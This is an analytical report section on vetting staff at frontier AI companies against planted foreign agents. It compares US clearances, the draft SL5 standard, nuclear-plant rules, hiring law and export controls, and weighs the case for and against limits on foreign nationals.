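People can't apply for a clearance themselves. A government agency, or a company with a classified contract, has to sponsor them for a job that requires classified information. Weights that a company has trained for its own products are not classified, so the company can't have an engineer cleared just because the engineer can copy them. Under a Department of Defense directive on private-sector staff, US citizens can hold a clearance, but immigrants can hold only a limited access authorization.

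The applicant starts with Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a questionnaire of more than 100 pages. It asks for about ten years of addresses, jobs and schools, and seven years of foreign travel and contacts with foreign governments. It also covers relatives abroad, debts, drug use and arrests. The applicant signs releases that let investigators obtain records from employers, schools and others. A deliberately false answer is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

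The form can't reveal a recruitment unless the applicant admits it. But a planted agent who is still in touch with a foreign service has to lie on the form, as Glenn Shriver did on the CIA's questionnaire, and prosecutors can later use that lie.

Investigators next check the form against records by taking fingerprints, ordering credit reports, searching court and police records, and confirming the applicant's degrees and jobs. Nearly all of these checks measure reliability, meaning whether applicants pay their debts and tell the truth about their past, and a well-chosen recruit may do both. Travel records are more useful against a planted agent because they can reveal a trip the applicant left out, as Shriver did with his 2007 trip to China.

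Investigators also ask the FBI, and other agencies where the applicant's history calls for it, to search their files for the applicant's name. This is the only routine step that can identify a planted agent directly, and it works only if a defector, an intercepted message or an earlier case has already put the name in the files. When MI6 hired Kim Philby, MI5's files contained nothing against him. West German officials found old reports on Günter Guillaume but accepted his denials.

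An investigator then interviews the applicant about the form and talks to references, colleagues, neighbours and sometimes a former spouse. These interviews can uncover a past the applicant has hidden. Someone who knew James Clark as a student might have mentioned the communist politics he lied about when he applied for his clearance. Interviews are less likely to uncover a recruitment, because few people know about it. The fellow student who introduced Ana Montes to Cuban intelligence knew about her recruitment, but was also working for Cuba. Some intelligence agencies add a polygraph, which an ordinary Top Secret clearance does not require.

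Officials called adjudicators then judge the results using the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), known as SEAD-4, which apply across the federal government. Of the 13 guidelines, five relate to possible recruitment: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, outside activities and personal conduct, which includes lying on the form. The other eight cover money, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, sexual behaviour, crime, the handling of protected information and the use of computers. These mostly help adjudicators judge whether someone is careless or open to pressure. Even the foreign influence guideline is largely about relatives and property that another country could exploit later.

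Adjudicators weigh the whole person and can excuse a problem that is old, minor or unlikely to recur. If doubt remains, they are supposed to refuse clearance. This leaves much to their judgement, and the reviewer who renewed Montes's access in 1991 used similar reasoning to excuse her old lie.

### Continuous vetting

People with a Top Secret clearance used to be reinvestigated about every five years, and those with a Secret clearance about every ten. At a hearing of the Senate Intelligence Committee (2024), one speaker traced this system to the 1940s and 1950s, when people with a clearance usually stayed in the same workforce for life. Investigators did nearly everything on paper and in person. After hackers broke into the Office of Personnel Management, which held the government's background investigations, the backlog grew to as many as 750,000 cases. At that time, a Top Secret clearance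 took about two years on average.

Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform that began in 2018, replaced the periodic investigations with continuous vetting. Computers regularly search criminal, financial, travel and other records for the names of people with clearances. When something turns up, an analyst checks that it concerns the right person and decides whether it matters. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs most American background investigations, enrolled the Pentagon's entire cleared workforce, more than three million people, in 2021. Those enrolled still have to update their forms every five years and report foreign travel and certain foreign contacts.

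Continuous vetting is best at detecting changes in someone's circumstances. It might have revealed David Boone's debts well before the Army's 1990 reinvestigation did. That makes it suited to detecting volunteers and people recruited in place, who account for most of the known American spies. It would have found little on Montes, who spied out of conviction.

A clearance system could still help against a planted agent. If a defector supplies a name years after the person was hired, the government can quickly check whether anyone with that name has a clearance. Concealing a foreign contact also breaks the reporting rules, so an employer can suspend an employee's access for it without proving why they concealed the contact.

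DCSA is also trying to speed up its checks. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an agency official who described using AI to make many very small decisions and then pass the results to a human. Faster checks have some security value, because an agency that can finish a check in days has less reason to grant access before it ends, as the Defense Intelligence Agency did with Montes.

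### Developed vetting in Britain

In the UK, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, the nearest equivalent of a Top Secret investigation is developed vetting. UK Security Vetting, a government body, collects a detailed questionnaire, checks criminal and credit records, examines the applicant's finances and has MI5 search its files. A vetting officer then interviews the applicant at length and usually speaks to referees. The process does not ordinarily include a polygraph.

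The British government, like the American one, vets people for its own work. An individual can't apply, and a company needs a government sponsor, usually through a contract. A DeepMind engineer on a classified project might go through developed vetting, but a colleague who can copy the weights of a commercial model couldn't be vetted this way. Employers can carry out the lowest British check, the baseline standard, themselves. It covers identity, the right to work, recent employment and unspent criminal convictions, and MI6 would have learned nothing useful about Philby from it.

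### Five levels of staff

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the private version, a preliminary draft (version 0.1) of a voluntary standard for protecting AI systems against the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force wrote it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the group as a project inside a non-profit with a working group on personnel security. Contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, though according to the draft, their names do not imply endorsement.

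The draft for AI labs is meant to protect against a far stronger opponent than the officers who paid Shriver $70,000. Thiergart and colleagues describe an operation equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and access that a state has built up over decades. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

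A company that follows the draft gives every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. It reviews the levels each year and whenever a job changes. Every employee completes a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the government's, and the company checks the answers against sources that private employers may legally use.

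| Level | Checks | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Private SF-86 | Confidentiality agreement; accept monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Private SF-86 | Report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Private SF-86; verified interviews with the employee and references | Give notice of travel; acknowledge the two-person rule |
| SenL-5 | As for SenL-4 | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving |

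The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1, and the interval shortens with each level, to 13 months at SenL-5. It also rescreens anyone who moves to a more sensitive job or whose behaviour sets off an alert. An employee who stays four years would be rescreened twice at the lowest level and three times at the highest. Under the old American system, most people with a Top Secret clearance would not have been rescreened in that time. The shorter intervals suit an industry where people change jobs quickly.

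Parts of the draft would have addressed failures in the Montes case. The draft allows provisional access during vetting only with extra safeguards. It also calls for a single insider-threat programme that brings together security, legal and personnel staff. The Defense Intelligence Agency had no such programme when it had to decide what to do about Montes's false degree. A company could just as easily let such a lie pass, particularly from a talented engineer whom a research team is eager to keep.

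The duties to report foreign contacts and travel also help honest employees. An employee approached by a stranger at a conference knows that the company wants to hear about it and whom to tell. A planted agent will not report meetings with the foreign intelligence service, so these duties help against one only if the company learns of a meeting some other way. That may be rare, since the company has no surveillance teams or intercepted messages.

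Collecting the forms also creates a danger, because they could be stolen. The hackers who broke into the Office of Personnel Management took background records on more than 21 million people, and American officials blamed China. A foreign service that stole a company's Private SF-86 forms would learn which employees are in debt, have relatives within its reach or have something to hide, and could use that to recruit people already in place. Since the draft asks for the form at every level, a company would hold this information even on staff who have no access to the weights. It would need to guard the forms almost as carefully as the weights, or collect less from people in less sensitive jobs.

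### What a company can't copy

| | US Top Secret clearance | Draft SL5 vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Source of information | SF-86; government and commercial records; interviews | Private SF-86; lawfully available private sources; interviews at SenL-4 and SenL-5 |
| Legal power | Statutes and presidential orders | The employee's consent and contract, within employment and privacy law |
| Penalty for lying | Loss of clearance; up to five years in prison | Ordinarily, loss of the job |
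| Counterintelligence files | Agencies search them | No access unless a government helps |

The weaker penalty for lying is a real disadvantage of private vetting. A planted agent who lies to a company risks little beyond the job, and the foreign service can try again with someone else. An agent who lies to the government can go to prison even if nobody can prove espionage, and prosecutors can use that threat to get a confession. The threat probably matters less as a deterrent, because a person who has agreed to spy has already accepted the risk of a much longer sentence.

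Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Security Priorities* that commercial background checks, which typically cover criminal records and past employment, can't identify troubling contacts with foreign intelligence. They contrast these checks with government investigations, which consider the whole person. Government investigations are broader, but their record is not as good as the contrast suggests. Several known American spies passed government screening while they were already spying.

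Much of what a company can copy from a government clearance has therefore worked badly against planted agents. The form and interviews are still useful against other spies, including employees whose debts or grievances might lead them to volunteer. They also make it harder for an intelligence service to find recruits, whose lives must stand up to questioning. But the search of intelligence files has the best chance of exposing a spy who has told nobody, and the draft has no private substitute for it.

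Companies have tried to narrow the gap by hiring former agency staff. Constantin, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence for "internal risk" roles. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic told the newspaper that it runs strict personnel vetting. Former officers know how foreign services recruit and can recognize a strange answer, but they lose their access to government files when they change jobs.

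### The draft's doubts about itself

Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance, but their first open question is whether private vetting can suffice for SL5 at all. They therefore also want two people to authorise sensitive operations on the weights, so that one person who has deceived the vetters can't act alone.

They suggest three ways for a government to help, and each would do something different:

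- Through a classified contract, a company could get real clearances for some of its staff. This uses existing law, but it covers only people who need classified information, and it mostly excludes foreign nationals.
- Through an information-sharing arrangement, an agency could check names against its files or warn a company about a particular threat. This supplies the missing evidence without clearing everyone.
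- Through a new law, Congress could allow the government to investigate people because they can reach the weights, whether or not they see anything classified. This would fit the problem best and would probably take longest.

In the appendix, Thiergart and colleagues also question how much monitoring is feasible under California and Illinois law. They leave open what would count as equivalent screening for people who are not US citizens or who work in offices abroad. A company can't easily verify ten years of someone's life in a country whose authorities may be running the operation against it.

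### Proposals for government help

*AI Security Priorities* is based on interviews with more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society, and on a later workshop that ranked possible projects. Better background checks for AI staff ranked tenth for cost-effectiveness and did not make the top ten for importance. Sharing information about threats and incidents ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The ranking reflects the opinions of a small group, but it fits the espionage record, in which a specific lead was usually more useful than another general check.

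Gekker and colleagues nevertheless propose extensive government vetting. In one version, the government would extend its clearance process to AI researchers in sensitive roles. In the other, it would carry out only selected parts of an investigation, such as a check for associations with foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. The second version is more promising against planted agents because it would supply the foreign intelligence check that companies lack, without requiring the government to spend months interviewing neighbours about an engineer's personal habits.

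They also want more companies to obtain facility clearances, which allow a company to handle classified work on its premises. Companies would need trained security officers and a system for processing staff. In return, they could receive classified warnings about the intelligence services targeting them. As a smaller step, the National Security Agency's AI Security Center could give companies unclassified information on how states target AI staff. A company's recruiters could use this without a clearance, though it would describe general methods and not name anyone.

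The proposal by Gekker and colleagues covers people who handle unpublished algorithms, training data and code, as well as those with access to weights. There is a good argument for this, because limits on copying files can't protect what staff remember, so a company has to rely more on choosing people it can trust. But deep vetting of this much larger group would raise the cost and the number of false alarms, and Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict rules could slow research and put off talented applicants.

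They estimate that companies could pay for SL3 within about a year and SL4 within two or three, but that SL5 needs at least five years and active support from national security agencies. That is hard to reconcile with the task force's target of 2028 or 2029 unless governments move quickly. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to speed up the work, which would cover personnel security as well as hardware and software.

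*Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, is more specific about how closely to vet each employee. Most staff would face only a check of immigration status and government lists. People who work with unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would also answer questions about substantive foreign contacts. The few who could move the weights or disable a model's safeguards would go through something close to a clearance, with a detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and criteria adapted from SEAD-4. A company would hold far fewer files of intimate personal information under this system than under the SL5 draft.

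Just Security also suggests that a government agency could keep any counterintelligence information to itself and send the company only a recommendation on whether to grant access. This would protect sources and avoid giving the company raw allegations about its own staff.

But nobody outside the agency could judge how good its recommendation was. A company that receives an unexplained "no" can't tell whether it rests on a defector's testimony or on a cousin who works for a foreign government, and applicants can't correct mistakes they aren't told about. A "yes" could also mislead, since it may only mean that the agency has nothing on file about the applicant. The agency could reduce both problems by saying how strong its evidence is and letting an independent official review refusals. It would also have to accept that rejecting a planted agent may warn the foreign intelligence service that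 its agent is under suspicion.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, as well as sharing threat intelligence, testing companies' defences and improving security at data centres.

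The memorandum lets companies decline a partnership, and it lets the agencies form one that has nothing to do with vetting. It does not specify whether an agency would search its files, train a company's investigators or only advise on a questionnaire. It also does not specify which employees an agency could check, or whether those employees could appeal. It creates no new powers and no right to assistance, and the agencies have to act within existing law and budgets.

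Even so, help on these terms could change the penalty for lying. If applicants were answering a federal agency as well as an employer, a deliberately false answer could be a crime under existing law. That would depend on who asked the questions and why, so a company would need to settle this with the agency before designing its form.

The 120 days ran out in early October 2026. Little is public about what the agencies did on vetting, and neither Constantin's November account of security at AI companies nor Anthropic's statement about its own vetting mentions government checks on staff. Some of this work may be secret, since an agency would have good reason not to announce which companies it helps, but the agencies may also have done nothing.

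*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a separate voluntary accord from September 2026 that focuses on internal controls, audits and board oversight. A board could reasonably ask an auditor to examine how the company vets its staff, but that falls short of a duty to vet them.

### Would Congress make vetting compulsory?

Only legislation could require vetting at companies that would not volunteer for it. Gekker and colleagues point to Section 1627 of the annual defence bill for 2026 as an example of how Congress might begin. Its framework for the physical and computer security of AI that the Department of Defense buys would cover insider threats, the workforce and suppliers. It would apply only to companies that contract with the department, so it would not cover a developer with valuable weights but no such contract. Gekker and colleagues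 also list questions lawmakers would still have to resolve, including how the president would designate companies, how officials would enforce the rules and how the government would protect trade secrets.

ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances, describes a legislative provision that lists insider-threat mitigation and clearance adjudications among measures for securing AI, alongside the protection of model weights. The site sees this as a sign that AI security is becoming more like clearance policy. Listing vetting falls well short of requiring it. A law that required it would have to say which jobs it covers, who investigates, who decides and what an employee can do about a wrong decision. It would also have to give companies some access to what the government knows, because otherwise they would be legally required to find planted agents without the evidence most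 likely to expose them.

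## What the law lets a private employer ask, and the question of foreign staff

Until Congress passes such a law, an American AI company must vet its engineers under the same employment rules as most other private employers. The company can ask every applicant whether they have ever worked for a foreign government or taken its money. The rules mostly limit how it can test the answer, how much it can conceal from the applicant, and how far it can treat people differently for being foreign.

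### Polygraphs and background reports

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring, or even suggesting, that an applicant take a lie detector test, and from punishing anyone who refuses. The ban covers voice-stress analysers and similar devices used to judge someone's honesty, so it probably applies to newer eye-tracking products too.

The Act exempts government employers, and it lets defence and intelligence agencies test some of their contractors' staff. An agency might therefore test an AI engineer who works on a secret contract, but not a colleague who works only on a commercial model. A private employer can ask for a test while investigating a specific loss, such as a theft of weights, if the employee had access to what was lost and the employer reasonably suspects them. It must explain the suspicion in writing and can't dismiss the employee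 on the result alone.

This ban probably does AI companies little harm, because polygraphs are so inaccurate for screening. The Act still permits tests about a known loss, which are likely to work better.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 applies when an employer pays an outside firm for a background report. The employer has to notify the applicant in a separate document and get written permission. If it intends to reject the applicant because of the report, it must first give them a copy so they can dispute any mistakes. A federal agency can withhold the report during a national security investigation if its head finds in writing that disclosure would cause certain kinds of harm, but private employers have no such exception.

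The federal rules are looser once an employer suspects someone. Since 2003, companies have been able to hire an outside investigator to look into suspected misconduct without warning the employee. If a company then acts against the employee, it must give them a summary of the findings but does not have to name its sources.

California also restricts the use of credit reports in hiring, with an exception for jobs that involve trade secrets. A company could probably use the exception for someone who will handle unreleased weights.

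### California's rule on showing candidates the report

Most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) adds to the federal duties. It covers outside reports on a person's character, reputation or way of life. The employer has to describe the inquiry in writing beforehand and get the applicant's authorisation. Applicants can ask for a copy of the report even if the company intends to hire them. An employer that violates an applicant's rights can owe them their actual losses or $10,000, whichever is greater.

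Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer, co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps companies and universities defend themselves against economic espionage. Lyons (2026), in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, argued that ICRAA in effect prevents companies from checking employees for foreign influence. He said a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". He asked Congress to override the state law and give technology companies federal authority to run such checks. He also wanted counterintelligence assessments to be required for every federal contractor and grant recipient.

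Lyons is right that disclosure can help a foreign service, because a planted agent who reads the report learns what the investigator found and missed, and the service can then prepare its next applicant better. But "prevents" is too strong, because the law he describes requires notice, consent and a copy, and a company willing to provide those can still run the check. Congress would have to change the federal Act as well as override ICRAA to let a company reject someone on the strength of a secret report, since the federal Act also requires the company to hand over a copy first.

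The main argument for keeping these protections is that background reports contain mistakes. An investigator who searches Chinese records for a common name spelled in Roman letters can easily attribute one person's job at a military institute to someone else. The applicant is most likely to notice the mistake. If the applicant never sees the report, the company loses a good engineer and the same error may turn up at the next employer. When planted agents are rare, nearly everyone a check flags is honest, so letting applicants see their reports mostly helps honest people.

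A typical commercial report also contains few secrets. It draws on court records, past employers and references. When an applicant inspects the files, ICRAA lets the firm that compiled the report withhold the names of people it interviewed. The sensitive evidence is usually in government files. If it stays there and the company receives only a recommendation, as Just Security suggests, much of the conflict with state law disappears. Just Security would also let Congress override ICRAA's procedures for certain sensitive AI jobs, leaving the protections in place for everyone else. That is easier to justify than Lyons's exemption for technology companies in general, because most of their employees have no access to anything a foreign intelligence service wants.

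### How nuclear power plants vet their staff

Private companies run most American nuclear power plants, and federal regulation requires them to vet anyone who will enter the protected parts of a plant without an escort. The requirement also covers contractors and people who could affect safety or security through a computer, even remotely. An AI company would need similar coverage, because an engineer can copy weights without entering the building that houses them.

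The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear plants, specifies the checks their operators must run. The operator confirms the applicant's identity and, for a foreign national, their immigration status. It reviews three years of employment, credit history and references, and has a psychologist assess the applicant. It also takes fingerprints, which the commission passes to the FBI for a criminal records search that Congress authorised in 1986. Most private employers have no access to FBI records and rely on commercial searches of court records, which can miss a conviction in another state.

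Vetting continues after the person starts work. Staff take random drug and alcohol tests and must report arrests. The operator trains them to notice worrying behaviour in colleagues, and a supervisor reviews each person every year. The operator repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years, or every three for some critical jobs.

The regulation is meant to establish that people are trustworthy and reliable and will not endanger the public, including by sabotage. It includes no specific check for foreign recruitment, and it has no step in which the operator asks an intelligence agency whether a foreign service has recruited the applicant. The FBI's criminal records are separate from its counterintelligence files. Checking Ana Montes's education might have exposed her false degree, but her arrangement with Cuba would not have appeared in a criminal record.

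Copying the nuclear scheme would therefore give AI companies legal backing and access to better criminal records, but not the evidence most likely to expose a planted agent. Congress would have to provide separately for a search of counterintelligence files.

The scheme also suggests that strict vetting doesn't require secrecy towards the applicant. Before making a final refusal because of an FBI record, a plant operator has to show the applicant the record and give them time to challenge it. Applicants it refuses can also ask for a review. These rights apply to criminal records, though, which are much less sensitive than a defector's testimony.

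### National origin and citizenship

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with at least 15 staff from discriminating by national origin. A company that questions only its foreign-born applicants about ties abroad risks breaking this law. Asking all applicants the same questions is safer legally. It is also better security, because questioning only the foreign-born would miss recruits like Glenn Shriver, who grew up in Michigan.

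Title VII has an exception for jobs subject to a government security programme. An employer can turn someone away for failing to meet a requirement that such a programme imposes under a statute or presidential order. A voluntary standard such as the SL5 draft would not qualify.

A separate immigration law bars most employers from rejecting US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. People on temporary work visas do not have this protection, but a company that accepted French visa holders and refused Chinese ones could face a claim of national origin discrimination under Title VII.

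Companies sometimes misjudge what export law requires. In 2023 the Department of Justice sued SpaceX, alleging that it had wrongly cited export controls to avoid hiring refugees and people granted asylum. Export law treats both groups like US citizens for this purpose. The department dropped the case in 2025, before anyone had ruled on whether SpaceX had discriminated.

### Deemed exports and technology control plans

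Export law restricts what a company can show some of its own staff. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is called a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the regulation, which treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer who was born in Shanghai and later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian. A permanent resident of the United States doesn't count as a foreign person.

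Whether a company needs a licence depends on the technology and the employee's country. According to Just Security, each application covers one person and includes a résumé, and the employee has to stay away from the controlled work until the government decides. Exceptions let nationals of partner countries see some technology without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Under the separate rules for defence technology, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

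A rule from January 2025 was set to make model weights a controlled technology. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, it covered the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 mathematical operations and required a licence to export them anywhere. But it exempted permanent, regular employees of companies based in a group of favoured countries from the deemed-export requirement. So even this broad rule was written on the assumption that such companies would go on employing foreign engineers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this as a policy of not enforcing it.

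Companies that handle controlled technology manage foreign employees' access through a technology control plan, a written procedure that sets out who may see what and under which conditions. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these controls, expects senior management to commit to the plan and expects it to cover physical and information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have used such plans for decades.

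Just Security calls for AI companies to adapt them. In most industries, a log of who opened which file shows fairly well what controlled information each person has seen. But an AI model can produce such information on request, for instance when staff test whether it could help someone build a weapon. Just Security therefore recommends logging what employees ask internal models and what the models answer. Companies could keep employees whom the law bars from controlled information off those tests and still let them use the model for other work.

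For screening, Just Security points to a defence-export rule under which nationality alone does not bar someone from access. The rule, written mainly for foreign companies that hold American defence technology, has them look for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, business ties or continuing contact with agents of those governments. Such contacts are more relevant to spying than nationality is, but finding them still depends heavily on what the employee discloses.

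A technology control plan also does little to identify an American citizen who works for a foreign intelligence service. Showing that person the technology is not a deemed export, even though the person could be committing a serious crime by passing it to the service.

### The restriction of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for all customers.

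The government was worried about misuse of the models, and nobody had accused Anthropic's foreign staff of spying. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the technique had revealed only minor, already known software flaws that other companies' models could also find. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Amazon had raised the concern and that the administration thought Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". Foreign employees lost access because the order used a rule about foreign persons to address a problem with the product.

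On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, along with a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, from the order's licence requirement for Mythos 5, but he kept the restrictions on Fable 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as saying that this included deemed exports. For two weeks, therefore, Anthropic had needed a licence to let a foreign employee use Mythos 5, and for 18 days it had needed one for Fable 5.

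In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on procedures for these and future models (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). None of these published terms concerns vetting staff. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

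The order's legal basis was weak. The department cited a power to control exports that might serve foreign military intelligence. Its regulations tie that power to particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the department applied it to foreigners of every nationality, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. The department also treated using a model over the internet as a release of technology, although three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had taken the opposite view of cloud software.

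The government's case is stronger for staff who work directly with weights. Unlike a customer who sends the model a question, an engineer who opens the file sees the weights, and that access is probably a release, according to the Harvard Law Review. A future order confined to weights would therefore be harder to challenge in court, though the department would still have to show that it had properly made weights controlled technology.

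No court has decided these questions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that the company dropped the case after access returned.

Companies have had little further guidance on foreign staff. In early August the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for the most advanced models but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was unclear even which models the framework covered. A November rule restricts remote use of advanced American chips and requires some overseas data centres to identify their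 users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). The rule deals with foreign customers of computing power and does not address employees.

### Who would be affected by a limit on foreign staff

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. Just Security, which cites the figure, notes that companies do not publish their own. The estimate includes people who have since become American citizens and Americans who studied abroad, so a ban on foreign nationals would remove a smaller share. It also covers leading researchers in general, and the share may differ among the few engineers who can copy weights.

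Many of these researchers come from China. According to MacroPolo figures cited by Just Security, 38 per cent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences around 2024 had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier.

In April 2026 senators sent the same questions to nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and asked for answers by 20 May (Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026)). The questions, which the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) published, include how many Chinese nationals have privileged access to model weights and which jobs, if any, are closed to them. Banks has also promoted a provision in the annual defence bill that would make AI companies with government contracts report potential insider threats, according to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*.

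Administration officials earlier went further and floated barring foreign employees from frontier models. Just Security, citing The Information, reports that industry objections kept the idea out of a June executive order. Yet the White House's August science and technology strategy calls for attracting and keeping leading foreign researchers in fields that matter to national security. *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (Graham, 2026) contrasts this with the previous year's National Security Strategy, which said global talent undercuts American workers.

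### The case for nationality limits

A good argument for limits is that a foreign government can pressure an engineer by threatening the engineer's parents, stopping relatives from leaving the country, or detaining the engineer on a visit home. Lyons says that the Chinese state uses family pressure and exit bans, and that a 2017 intelligence law exposes Chinese citizens to prison if they refuse to cooperate. An American employer can do little to protect the relatives. In the PERSEREC database, too, spies with foreign ties were much more likely than others to have been recruited by a foreign service.

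A limit on nationality also spares a company the difficult job of verifying someone's past abroad. It needs no psychologist or investigator and is easy to apply consistently.

Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in 2026 that China would use various intelligence methods to steal American AI technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Their testimony supports protecting AI companies better, but it doesn't establish whether barring foreign staff is a good way to do so. Congress has had a similar debate about the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, whose foreign scientists were the subject of the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Senate Hearing 119-45*.

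### The case against them

Citizenship is a poor guide to who is under pressure. A naturalised American whose parents live in Beijing is as exposed to it as a Chinese colleague with parents there, but a rule against foreign nationals would exclude only the colleague. It would also exclude a Chinese citizen who came to the United States as a child and has no close family left in China.

Several of the most damaging planted agents were citizens of the countries they betrayed, so a nationality rule would not have excluded them. Kim Philby was British, Gabriele Gast and Rainer Rupp were West German, and Kendall Myers was American. These cases are limited evidence, though, because the jobs they took were generally open only to citizens or, at NATO, to nationals of member states, and foreign services had to recruit people who qualified. A service targeting a private company that hires internationally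 has more choice, and might find its own nationals easier to recruit and control.

The same cases suggest that a service would respond to a ban by recruiting Americans. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that 400 people apply for posts with access to weights, and 100 of them are nationals of a country that has planted two agents among the applicants. If both agents are nationals, a ban stops both and turns away 98 honest people. If the service replaces one of them with an American, the ban stops one agent and turns away 99 honest people. If it replaces both, the ban stops neither and turns away 100 honest people. Finding willing Americans would take time and some attempts would fail, so a ban could still delay the service. But Chinese intelligence has already tried to place an American, Shriver, in the CIA.

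Losing these researchers harms security as well as business. Just Security observes that China is the main alternative destination for them and actively recruits foreigners, including those with no ties to the country. An engineer who has to leave an American company takes home several years of knowledge about how it trains its models, which a ban on access to weights can't erase. The company may then have helped a rival more than most of the employees it excluded would have.

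Wrongful suspicion also does lasting harm. In the 1990s the US government investigated Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, for espionage. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear secrets, and he spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. In 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count, prosecutors dropped the rest, and the judge apologised for how the government had treated him. Lee had broken security rules, but the government never charged him with spying. He was a US citizen, so his case also shows that people can face suspicion because of their background even after they naturalise.

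Lyons, who wants tougher checks than most, also says the response should target the Chinese party-state and not Chinese people. He says Chinese researchers are often the first victims of the system, and that many who join government recruitment programmes don't know who is behind them. Such a researcher may face pressure later but is not a planted agent.

Lyons proposes protecting people who report coercion, including with immigration benefits, instead of prosecuting them. A company could adopt a small part of this by promising that employees who report a threat to their family will keep their jobs, even if they have to work without access to the weights for a time. A nationality ban would undermine that promise, because foreign employees who expect the company to treat them as suspects have a strong reason to say nothing.

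Limits based on access are easier to defend than a general ban on foreign staff. The few people who can copy weights would face close questions about their contacts, travel and relatives, whatever their nationality. Most foreign researchers would work without that access. Some would still lose a post because the company could not verify their past or because the government refused a licence. They should at least know which reason applied, since the government decides on licences, but the company might change its own decision if it had more evidence about their past.

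## How planting someone differs at private firms and contractors

Soviet and East German planted agents mostly waited five to eight years for access, because they had to finish a degree and build a career that a government would trust. An AI company may hire a stranger within weeks, and it relies on outside firms whose staff it never interviews. A foreign service could therefore get someone in sooner. But a stolen model goes out of date much faster than most government secrets, which reduces the reward for waiting.

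### How soon an agent could reach the weights

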